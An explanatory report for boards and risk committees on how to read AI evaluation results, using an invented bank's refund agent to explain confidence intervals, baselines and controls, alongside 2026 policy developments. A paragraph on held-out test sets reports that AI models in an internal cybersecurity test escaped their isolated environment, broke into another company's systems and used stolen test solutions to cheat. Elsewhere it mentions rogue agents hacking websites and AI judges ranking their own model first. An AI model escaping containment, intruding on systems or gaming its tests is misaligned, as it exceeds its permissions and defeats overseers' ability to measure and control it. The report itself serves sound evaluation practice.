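# Reporting uncertainty, controls and negative results in AI evaluations to boards and risk committees

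## Who receives AI evaluation results and what they have to decide

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Safeguards are measures for preventing harm, such as filters, permission limits and monitoring. Developers evaluate new models before releasing them, and organisations that buy those models often run their own tests before putting a system in front of customers. In a company, the results then go to the board or the risk committee, a smaller group, usually of board members, that oversees the organisation's risks. These people have to make a decision based on tests they did not run.

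Directors rarely see the tests themselves. They see a summary, perhaps two pages in a long board pack, and use it to decide whether to let a system launch, hold it back or limit what it may do. How well they decide depends a good deal on whether the summary tells them how uncertain a result is, what the testers compared it with, what they looked for and did not find, and what went wrong.

### Four kinds of evaluation

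Ability tests measure what a system can do at its best. Testers set tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and count the successes. A high score can be good news because the product works, or bad news because the same skill would help an attacker, and a committee needs to know which.

Behaviour tests measure what a system tends to do across many ordinary and awkward situations, including whether it invents a policy, gives in to a pushy customer, or takes actions nobody requested. What a system tends to do can differ from what it is able to do. For example, a chatbot may state a company's refund rules perfectly and still break them when a customer claims that a manager has already agreed.

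Safeguard testers try to get past a protection, or stage a forbidden action to see whether monitoring detects it. Their result applies to the versions of the model and safeguard they tested, and it becomes outdated when an engineer changes either one.

Trials with human users are slow and expensive, and they usually cover fewer cases than scripted tests. But people do things that the writers of test scripts did not foresee, so these trials also reveal problems that no script contains, such as customers believing a wrong answer because it came in a confident tone.

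Leading AI developers typically evaluate their models during training, before deployment and again after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of their policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A committee that has approved a system should therefore expect to see it again.

### An invented bank

Suppose a bank wants to put an AI agent on its customer chat (the bank and all figures about it are invented). An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. This one can look up an account, explain a charge and issue a refund without staff involvement. The bank licenses the underlying model from a developer, which publishes its own evaluation results in a model report (some developers call it a system card or a model card). The bank's testers then test the finished agent, with its instructions, spending limits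 and connection to the payment system. The paper that goes to the risk committee draws on both sets of results.

Before testing began, the invented bank's committee set a threshold, a result level that triggers a stated decision. If the agent makes more than one harmful error per 10,000 conversations, it will not launch with the power to issue refunds. The committee counts an error as harmful if it costs a customer or the bank money, or shows one customer's details to another. At exactly the permitted rate, a million conversations would include a hundred harmful errors.

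Setting the threshold before seeing the result matters because directors who wait will argue from the figure in front of them, usually alongside a project team with a launch date. AI developers have accepted the same principle for much larger dangers. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to assess whether their models had breached risk thresholds, monitor how close a model was to a breach, and explain how they had chosen the thresholds.

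### From the test log to the committee

Evaluation results start as a full log of each test conversation, which records what the simulated customer wrote, what the agent replied, which account it opened and what the payment system returned. Graders, who may be people or another AI model, mark each conversation as harmful or not. The testers put the counts into a technical report, along with the agent's version and the marking rules. A manager condenses that report into a summary, which somebody in the risk department may reduce to one line on a dashboard with a green light next to it.

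Each step leaves out information, because no director can read thousands of conversations, but the people deciding what to leave out do not know which details will matter to the decision. In the invented bank, sixty test conversations broke off when the simulated payment system timed out. The testers reasonably left them out of the count, because the test equipment had failed and the agent had not, and they recorded this in a note to the technical report. The manager had one page to fill and dropped the note. Nobody lied or was careless by the standards of their own job, yet the committee sees an error rate without knowing that sixty conversations are missing from it. Those conversations matter because live payment systems also time out, and an agent that tries again after a time-out may pay the same refund twice.

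Summaries of evaluation results tend to drop qualifications first, because caveats are harder to fit into a table than numbers. They also lose information less noticeably when they use one name for different systems. For example, "the agent" may mean the developer's bare model in one document, the bank's test version with a $50 refund limit in another, and the launch version with a $500 limit in the proposal that the committee has to approve. Calling all three "the agent" in a summary makes three separate pieces of evidence look like one finding. Directors can't fix this by asking good questions unless they have some hint of the problem.

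### What a committee can do with a result

A risk committee can approve a system, restrict it, delay it, ask for more tests, or accept a risk that the tests have not ruled out, and it needs different evidence for these choices.

Approval is right when the evidence shows that the system meets the threshold. For the invented bank, the testers must have given good reason to believe that the harmful-error rate is below 1 in 10,000. A lack of evidence that the rate is too high is not enough.

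The committee's most practical choice is often to restrict the agent. It could let the agent answer questions and leave refunds to staff, cap each refund at $50, or open the service to 1% of customers and monitor the results. But the restriction has to match the problem. A cap limits the loss from each wrong refund but doesn't make wrong refunds less frequent, so an agent that fails a threshold based on the number of errors would still fail it. Leaving refunds to staff prevents the agent from issuing wrong ones, though the agent could still mislead a customer or reveal someone's details.

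Delay keeps customers in the queue and the bank paying for the old service. It is worthwhile if something will change in the meantime, such as a repair, a new version of the model, or the completion of an outside test that is nearly finished. A request for more tests looks similar in the minutes, but directors also have to say what they want to find out and which result would lead them to which decision, because otherwise the request only causes delay.

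Accepting a stated risk means going ahead although the evidence falls short. This can be sensible, because the threshold may have been too strict or the existing service may be worse than the new one. The acceptance is real only if the directors record how much harm they are prepared to see, who will bear it (often customers), how long the permission lasts and what would end it. The danger is that a committee accepts a risk without choosing to. Boards take many papers "for noting", and directors who only note an evaluation summary have in practice let the launch go ahead without being able to say what risk they agreed to.

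Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models, face a more consequential version of the same choice. The policies that METR compared include conditions under which the developer must halt development or deployment because its safeguards are inadequate. The three companies in the comparison were more tentative about the role of boards, saying they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

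### The White House accord and its dates

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name appears to refer to AI in general, as Trump directed the federal government to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the signing followed a series of hacks by rogue OpenAI agents, one of them aimed at an Australian government website.

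The accord sets out four layers of responsibility (quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as their developers intend), with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board is to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify.

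Directors cannot make sure a problem is fixed if they have never heard of it, so a committee that receives only good news cannot carry out that last duty under the accord.

The promise has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, no government certification process, and no detailed standard for what the auditors must test. The accord also does not specify who will do the auditing or who counts as independent. Eastland adds that the text states that companies "should" put the layers in place, and that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators.

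A few days after the signing, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its members met the companies on 3 December, and the White House published a timetable the same day. Stan (2026) sets out the commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company undertook |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
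| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Bring minimum company standards for those safeguards into force |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors, which would check compliance |

The final row is the weakest commitment. In the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies only "will aim to have" the committee meet by then. A company may also hire its auditor on the last day of December and convene its directors a month later, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. The directors could well meet without an audit to review standards that the company completed the same week.

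The directors' first task is also narrow. They review compliance with the accord by checking whether the company has put in place the team, auditor and standards it promised. They could confirm all three and still not know how often a particular model misbehaves. Deciding whether to release a model requires evaluation results, but the published timetable gives no date for the committee to receive them.

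### Two meanings of "control"

The signatories of the accord used "controls" to mean protective measures, as do auditors and bankers, and most directors will understand the word that way. To an experimenter, a control is a comparison condition, a version of the test run without the thing under study to show what difference that thing makes.

Both senses of "control" can come up in the same meeting. Suppose the invented bank has a safeguard that blocks refunds to any account other than the one that paid. A director asks whether the tests included controls. The tester thinks the question is about comparison runs and truthfully says yes, because her team repeated the same conversations with the block switched off. The director thinks she means that the block was on.

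The two meanings of "control" are connected. A safeguard is useful if harm is rarer with it than without it, and only a comparison can establish that. If the invented bank's agent sends out as many wrong refunds with the block on as with it off, the block is useless, even if it runs exactly as designed. The accord's outside auditors are to assess whether the protective measures "are operating as intended", and an auditor could truthfully confirm that for a measure that prevents very little. Committees would avoid the confusion by calling the protective measure a safeguard and keeping "control" for the comparison.

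### What the law and the supervisors add

EU law requires some of this testing. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act places four obligations on providers of the most advanced models. They must evaluate their models to find and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers on the scale of a whole society; assess and mitigate possible risks of that kind; track and report serious incidents; and secure their models against digital and physical attack. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these obligations into working procedures. Providers may demonstrate compliance by other means, but CSET judged the Code's Safety and Security chapter to go far beyond industry practice.

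Regulators may also read the evaluation results that go to the board of such a provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission begins enforcement, which can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Directors who approved a release based on a thin summary may later have to answer to officials who have requested the full version. The invented bank only buys a model, so these duties fall on its supplier.

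US bank supervisors have long issued guidance on models, by which they traditionally mean quantitative tools such as credit scores. On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced the guidance that had stood since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) extends it to every institution the FDIC supervises. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a briefing by the consultancy Patomak, the guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, so it does not cover an AI agent that pays out money.

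The guidance also does not set strict rules for the systems it does cover. KPMG (2026) explains that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but will if poor risk management is accompanied by unsafe or unsound practices or a breach of law. The agencies also said in April that they planned to ask for information about generative and agentic AI, so the gap in coverage may close.

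Even if the invented bank were American and very large, its committee would have supervisory guidance for the credit-scoring model but none for the agent that issues refunds. General law would still apply to the agent's mistakes. But the directors themselves set the standard the agent has to meet, an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and they have to judge whether the testers' evidence can support a claim about errors that rare.

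## Uncertainty: what the margin around a score covers and what it leaves out

Errors as rare as 1 in 10,000 need special treatment because a test may contain none. The source of uncertainty is easier to see in a more ordinary score. Suppose the invented bank's testers ask the agent 100 customer questions about fees, lost cards and disputed payments, and it answers 83 correctly. On another 100 questions of the same kind, it might have scored 79% or 88% because the new set happened to contain a few more or a few fewer of the questions it gets wrong.

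A confidence interval is a range that testers compute from their results to show how much the score could vary with the luck of which questions were in the test. If they repeated the test many times with fresh questions and computed a 95% interval the same way each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true score, meaning the share of all questions of that kind that the agent would get right.

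### Computing the interval

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for questions with right or wrong answers. For the invented bank the arithmetic goes like this:

1. Multiply the share right by the share wrong: 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.1411.
2. Divide by the number of questions: 0.1411 / 100 = 0.001411.
3. Take the square root, which gives 0.0376, or about 3.8 percentage points. This is the standard error, the typical distance between a test score and the true score.
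4. Multiply by 1.96, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The margin is 7.4 points either way, so the interval runs from about 76% to 90%.

For the same result, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives a range of 74% to 89%. (The network is an international group of government bodies that test AI.) Those figures match the Wilson formula, which pulls the range towards 50% and works better when a test is small or a score is close to 0 or 100%. The plain formula gives a perfect score a margin of zero, even though 100 right answers don't prove that the agent never fails. Testers who see no failures should instead report an upper bound on the failure rate.

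Testers need four times as many questions to halve the margin, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The invented bank would need about 5,400 questions to know its 83% score to within one point.

AAIMES Network describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if testers repeated the evaluation with similar questions. This is approximately right, but chance affects the repeat's score too, so on average only about five in six repeats would score inside the first interval.

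### Comparing two systems

A rival agent gets 87 out of 100. Its Wilson interval is 79% to 92%, which overlaps the first agent's 74% to 89%, and many readers would call that a tie. Some leaderboards make this a rule. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, which ranks models on very hard academic questions, counts one model as better than another only if its whole interval is above the other's.

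The better method is to compute an interval for the difference itself. The standard errors of the two scores are 3.8 and 3.4 points. Testers square them, add the squares and take the square root to get the standard error of the difference, 5.0 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of 9.9 points. The rival leads by 4 points, with an interval from about −6 to +14. The bank can't say which agent is better, and it can't say that they are equally good, because the interval includes a 14-point lead, which would be a strong reason to switch.

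With more questions, the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. If the two agents score 83% and 87% on 1,000 questions each, their intervals are 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, which still overlap. But the interval for the difference runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, so the rival's lead is unlikely to be luck. The overlap rule misses this because it allows for one score being unusually high and the other unusually low at the same time, which is rare.

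The overlap rule is cautious on a leaderboard, because it avoids announcing winners too early. It is less safe when a committee wants to know whether an update has made an agent worse, because a real decline would be reported as "no significant change" if the intervals overlapped.

Testing both agents on the same questions sharpens the comparison. Suppose the invented bank does this and gets these results:

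| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank's agent right** | 81 | 2 |
| **Bank's agent wrong** | 6 | 11 |

The totals are still 83 and 87. But the agents got the same result on 92 of the questions, so a harder set would have lowered both scores together, and that effect cancels out when the scores are compared. The gap between the scores comes entirely from the other eight questions. Miller's formula for paired results gives a standard error of 2.8 points, and the interval for the difference narrows to about −1.5 to +9.5. Testers who gave each agent its own set of questions would need more than three times as many to get an interval this narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), earlier work by Wang also showed that pairing can make a comparison several times more powerful.

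The invented bank's interval still includes zero, so 100 questions are too few even with pairing. Pairing also requires the result for every question, which a published average doesn't include. A bank choosing between two suppliers would have to run both systems itself or persuade both suppliers to share their results for each question.

### These questions, similar questions and real customers

A score of 83% can be an estimate of how well the agent does on these 100 questions, how well it would do on others like them, or how well it will do with customers. The uncertainty is different for each.

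NIST, the US standards agency, separated the first two of these in its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test questions, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

With benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is that an AI system may answer the same question differently on another try. Testers can reduce this by asking each question several times and averaging the results. Generalised accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be included in the test, and repetition doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Miller works through a case in which the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions, from almost zero to almost 100%. Asking each question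 twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Summaries often count repeated runs of the same question as separate questions, which can make the margin too small. If the invented bank's testers ask each of their 100 questions five times, somebody will write "500 test conversations", and putting 500 into the formula gives a margin of 3.3 points. If the agent answers each question the same way every time, the correct margin for similar questions is still 7.4 points.

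Keller and colleagues recommend a method that other fields have long used, the generalised linear mixed model. In a common form it works as follows:

1. Testers record whether each answer was right, for every AI system, every question and every repeat.
2. The model gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty. The higher the ability compared with the difficulty, the likelier a right answer.
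3. It treats the difficulties as a random draw from a wider range of possible difficulties, and estimates the shape of that range from the whole table of results.
4. Testers then calculate how often a given system would be right on a new question drawn from that range, with an interval that allows for the draw.

NIST tested the methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). Its summary, *New Report*, shows the GPQA-Diamond results. The methods gave similar scores but margins of different widths. For generalised accuracy, the simple average had the widest margin, averaging repeated tries narrowed it, and the mixed model narrowed it further. For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gave margins that were too wide because it included uncertainty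 from sampling the questions, which doesn't apply to a fixed set.

Some pairs of models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For a buyer, that is good evidence that one model is better at the benchmark's questions, but weak evidence about how the two compare on other questions.

The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, so they are reliable only if those assumptions hold. NIST points out that testers can check some of them. In one check, the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned were only weakly related to which questions the AI models got wrong. If the invented bank's testers sorted conversations into "routine" and "hard" by their own judgement, their labels might be just as weakly related to the AI's errors.

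Neither kind of accuracy is enough to determine how the agent will do with customers, whose questions don't come from the test set. Suppose two agents at the invented bank each handle 96% of routine requests correctly, but one handles 50% of disputes correctly and the other 70%. If a tenth of the test questions are disputes, the agents get nearly the same score, 91.4% and 93.4%. If the bank raises its fees and half of the real conversations become disputes, they handle 73% and 83% correctly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examines 25 popular benchmarks and finds that this kind of mismatch is common.

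Customers also phrase things in ways that the testers didn't. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures the effect by rewording the same questions. On a set of school maths problems, the median model scored 93.8%, yet a typical model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly in the original wording. It could also solve 64% of the questions it had failed when they were worded some other way.

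Testers can narrow the gap, but not close it, by sampling real customer messages with the bank's permission and customers' details removed. Customers change how they behave once the agent is live. NIST researchers wrote in March 2026 that tests before deployment are valuable, but that there is a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings.

### When 100 questions are worth 13

The formulas so far treat every question as a separate piece of evidence. But test writers often take one scenario, such as a customer disputing a hotel charge, and write ten versions with different names and amounts. An agent that misunderstands hotel charges will probably fail all ten, so the testers learn little more from ten failures than from one.

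Statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each group (or cluster), and r is the correlation within groups. An r of 0 means that the result on one version gives no hint about the others, and an r of 1 means that all versions succeed or fail together. For 100 questions in ten groups of ten, the formula gives:

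| Correlation within groups (r) | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0.74 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 |

The 0.74 in the table is a measured value from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). Qiu had a small maths model answer school maths problems built from templates, each with many variants, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each.

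The change did not show in the width of the ordinary 95% interval, which stayed at about 13.5 points. But the share of these intervals that contained the model's score on the full pool of problems fell from 99% to 51%.

If the invented bank's 100 questions were ten scenarios in ten versions each, with the same correlation, the interval around its 83% score would be about 56% to 95% instead of 74% to 89%.

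The correlation depends heavily on the material. In a test of software repairs, where the tasks come from a dozen code repositories, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Miller found similar variation when he corrected the standard errors of Anthropic models on three benchmarks for this correlation. The correction made them 10% larger on one reading test, nearly twice as large on maths questions translated into several languages, and three times as large on another reading test. Tripling the standard error widens the interval as much as cutting the number of questions to a ninth.

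A test with very few groups has too little data to estimate reliably how correlated the results within each group are. Qiu took the figure from earlier results and widened the intervals to match. The widened intervals contained the right score 93% to 98% of the time for ordinary scores, but as little as 76% of the time where a model gets credit for one success in 16 attempts. The invented bank could use an earlier round of testing in the same way if somebody recorded which conversations came from which scenario. A director who has only the summary can still ask how many separate scenarios the conversations came from.

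### What one average hides

Two agents with the same score and interval can suit very different uses. Suppose both of the invented bank's candidates score 83% over five runs of the test. The first fails the same 17 questions every time, all about joint accounts. The second could fail on any question, and does so about one time in six. The bank could launch the first agent and send joint-account questions to staff, but routing questions by topic would not prevent the second agent's failures.

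NIST found a milder version in its data. The models averaged about 83% on both reading simple tables and judging logical arguments. They tended to get a given table question either consistently right or consistently wrong, while their answers to a single argument question varied more between attempts.

NIST has also drafted general guidance, AI 800-2, on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and gives 31 March 2026 as the deadline for comments. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of tries per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and that nobody should present a single run as proof that a system is reliable.

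In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. To measure consistency, the researchers took the share of successes on a task, doubled it, subtracted one and squared the result. An agent that succeeds all five times or fails all five times scores 1, because its behaviour is equally predictable in either case. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

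Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability combines consistency, steadiness under changed conditions and awareness of likely failure. Over two years of releases, it improved only slightly on the assistant tasks and moderately in customer service. Most agents coped well with injected technical faults such as failed connections, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded.

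The newest models broke the customer-service rules much less often than older ones. But across all the models, the most common violation was still wrong charges and refunds, the failure the fictional bank is most concerned about.

The customer-service figures come from only 26 tasks and one agent setup, so they support the general pattern better than any ranking of particular models, and a bank would have to measure its own agent.

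Google researchers found a similar gap on much simpler material. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. To qualify, a starting question had to be one that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and it had to pass a review for being simple, relatable and startling to get wrong.

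The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further. Across all 18, the difference between succeeding at least once in four tries and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

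The researchers picked questions that a model had already answered wrongly, so the 85.8% is not a failure rate for everyday use. The test also covers only single questions, without tools or long conversations. It does show that a model with a score of 97% can still answer easy questions unreliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the danger would be greater for a bank whose agent reads photographs of receipts than for one whose agent handles only text. Models have made significant progress on the test over six months, according to Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, so these figures will date quickly.

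### What no interval covers

The usual formula for the margin assumes that every mark is correct. In many evaluations an AI model does the marking, and the choice of marker can matter more than the choice of questions. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft with 120 simulated conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might deceive a user. They gave the same transcripts to three AI judges. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 judged 80% of the conversations acceptable, GPT-5.5 itself 82%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 95%. A 90% interval around 82% runs from roughly 75% to 87%, so the Grok figure lies far outside it.

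The two judges with nearly equal totals still disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations. When the Microsoft team tested all three models, the ranking depended on the judge, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each placed their own model first.

People make marking errors too. The customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used originally had 50 airline tasks, but they kept only 26 because the other 24 contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. An agent that did the right thing on a faulty task would have lost the mark, and running it a thousand times would only have made the testers more confident in the wrong score.

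Contaminated data, by contrast, pushes scores up. Once a test is public, its questions may end up in the data developers use to train later models, which may then score well from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares this to a student who has received the exam paper in advance, and concludes that current scores mix memory with real ability. The interval around such a score can be narrow even when the score is far too high.

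Testers can protect themselves by keeping questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The invented bank has an advantage because its test conversations have never been public. It would lose that advantage if it sent them all to the supplier to help fix the agent and then reused them in the retest.

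A test can also be accurate and clean and still measure the wrong thing. In the invented example, the committee's threshold is for harmful errors, but the 83% counts correct answers. Many of the 17 wrong answers may be harmless, such as an outdated branch opening time, and some of the 83 right ones may come from conversations where the agent also refunded the wrong amount. The testers can't calculate the rate of harmful errors from the 83%, so they have to mark for harm separately.

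### Do intervals give directors false precision?

There is a reasonable case for leaving intervals out of board papers. A range such as "74% to 89%" looks like a scientific account of everything that could be wrong with the score, but it covers only the chance variation from which questions were in the test. A director who sees only "83%" may remain suspicious of it.

The best evidence that the usual margin around a score can be too narrow comes from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. He had three AI judges mark 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the variation in marks, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Once he allowed for the choice of judge and the wording of instructions, the usual standard errors were 53%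 to 70% too small in his applications, so the correct margins were roughly two to three times as wide.

Adding questions narrows the usual interval but does not correct for an overly lenient judge, so the interval narrows around the wrong number. In Messing's simulations, intervals that ignored this error contained the correct value less often as the number of questions grew.

But these omissions are a reason to improve the intervals. Messing shows that a small pilot, using several judges and several wordings of the instructions on the same material, is enough to estimate the missing uncertainty and include it in the margin. On the safety benchmark, going from one judge and one wording to three of each cut the standard error by about half, at nine times the cost. Qiu also corrects intervals to account for clustered questions. Some intervals are too wide, as NIST found for benchmark accuracy,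 so a director can't assume that the true margin is always bigger than the reported one.

Reporting 83% without a margin is worse for the decision, because directors may treat the rival's 87% as a win without realizing that 100 questions are too few to separate the two scores. Words such as "high confidence" would hide that too, and nobody could check them.

Some doubts don't belong in a margin, though. Messing distinguishes the reliability of a measurement from the correctness of the judges, which only outside evidence such as expert marking can establish. If all three judges miss the same kind of error, the corrected interval doesn't account for it. Nor does it account for contamination, or for the sixty conversations that the invented bank's testers left out after the time-outs. A report has to describe these problems in words beside the interval and give some indication of whether each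 would raise or lower the score.

Directors can test how much the margin matters by asking whether their decision would change if the margin were two or three times as wide. Suppose the hypothetical committee would let the agent answer questions, but not issue refunds, if it got at least 70% right. An interval of 74% to 89% is entirely above that threshold. If the margin were twice as wide, the lower end would fall below 70%, and the committee would have a reason to pay for a second judge or more scenarios before deciding.

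## Controls: what a result is compared with

If the invented bank's agent clears a 70% pass mark, it meets the directors' own standard for answering questions, but they don't yet know whether customers would be better off than they are today. To find out, they need a baseline, which is the result on the same task with people, an older system or no system.

Suppose the testers give the same 100 cases to the bank's current staff, who resolve 81. The agent resolved 83, but the uncertainty range for that two-point lead runs from about −9 to +13 points if the two sets of answers are unrelated. The test therefore doesn't show whether the agent does better than the staff.

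Then a director asks how long the staff had for each case. They usually spend eight minutes, but the testers wanted to finish in a day and allowed four. A second group with the same experience works at the normal pace and resolves 91. The agent now looks worse than the people it would replace, and the bank would be accepting perhaps eight more unresolved cases per hundred in return for shorter queues and lower costs.

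Both staff figures are correct. If staff get four minutes a case on Monday mornings, when the queue is longest, 81 is the right baseline for Mondays. But a manager who writes "on a par with staff" leaves out the time limit that produced the tie. A short label such as "staff, half the usual time, 81" would keep it.

### Seven kinds of control

Seven kinds of control come up often in AI evaluations, and they guard against different mistakes.

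| Control | What the testers run | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | People do the same tasks under stated conditions | Calling a score good or bad without knowing how hard the tasks are |
| Existing system | The older product does the same tasks | Crediting a new system with what the old one already did |
| No-AI arm | One group in a trial works without AI | Crediting AI with results that people would have got alone |
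| Ablation | The same system runs with one part removed | Crediting the wrong part of the system |
| Held-out question set | The system answers questions that its developers never had | Mistaking memory for ability |
| Positive control | The test runs on a case known to contain the fault | Trusting a test that can't find the fault |
| Negative control | The test runs on a case known to be free of the fault | Counting false alarms as faults |

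A held-out set is most useful when compared with a set the developer has seen. If the invented bank had sent its 100 questions to the supplier, it could write 100 new ones in the same way and run both sets. A score of 94 on the old questions and 83 on the new ones would suggest about 11 points came from familiarity with the questions.

Test answers have to be kept from the model as well as the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models obtained test solutions there and used them to cheat.

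### How a human baseline goes wrong

Time is only one of the conditions that can bias a human baseline. Testers at the invented bank might use whoever is free, often new hires, or the team's best people, whom a manager offers knowing they will be scored. Staff at their desks can ask a colleague or look up an old complaint, and a test that doesn't allow this makes the agent look better by comparison. If an AI judge marks the agent's answers and a supervisor marks the staff's, a small gap between the scores may only reflect differences in how the two mark.

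Human baselines are also often based on only a few people. If one employee answered all 100 cases, the staff score of 81 is only that employee's score. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES Network), recommends validated, statistically robust baselines. A committee paper should therefore give the number of people behind the staff score and its margin of error.

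METR's best-known benchmark depends on human baselines. It rates software tasks by how long they take people, then reports the length of the tasks AI models can complete. If the people METR timed were unusually slow, every model would appear able to handle longer tasks than it can. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design doesn't justify its influence.

### The METR developer trial

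Comparing what people can do with an AI system to what they can do alone requires a trial with human participants. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people and AI interact.

METR ran such a trial between February and June 2025, and the result surprised nearly everyone involved. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects were large and mature, with over a million lines of code on average and strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The trial went like this:

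1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add.
2. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. If AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. If it was not, they had to do without generative AI but could still use search engines.
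5. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including changes that reviewers requested.

The developers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether AI would be allowed. This order matters because some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise those numbers by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. The coin flip also kept developers from saving AI for the tasks that suited it.

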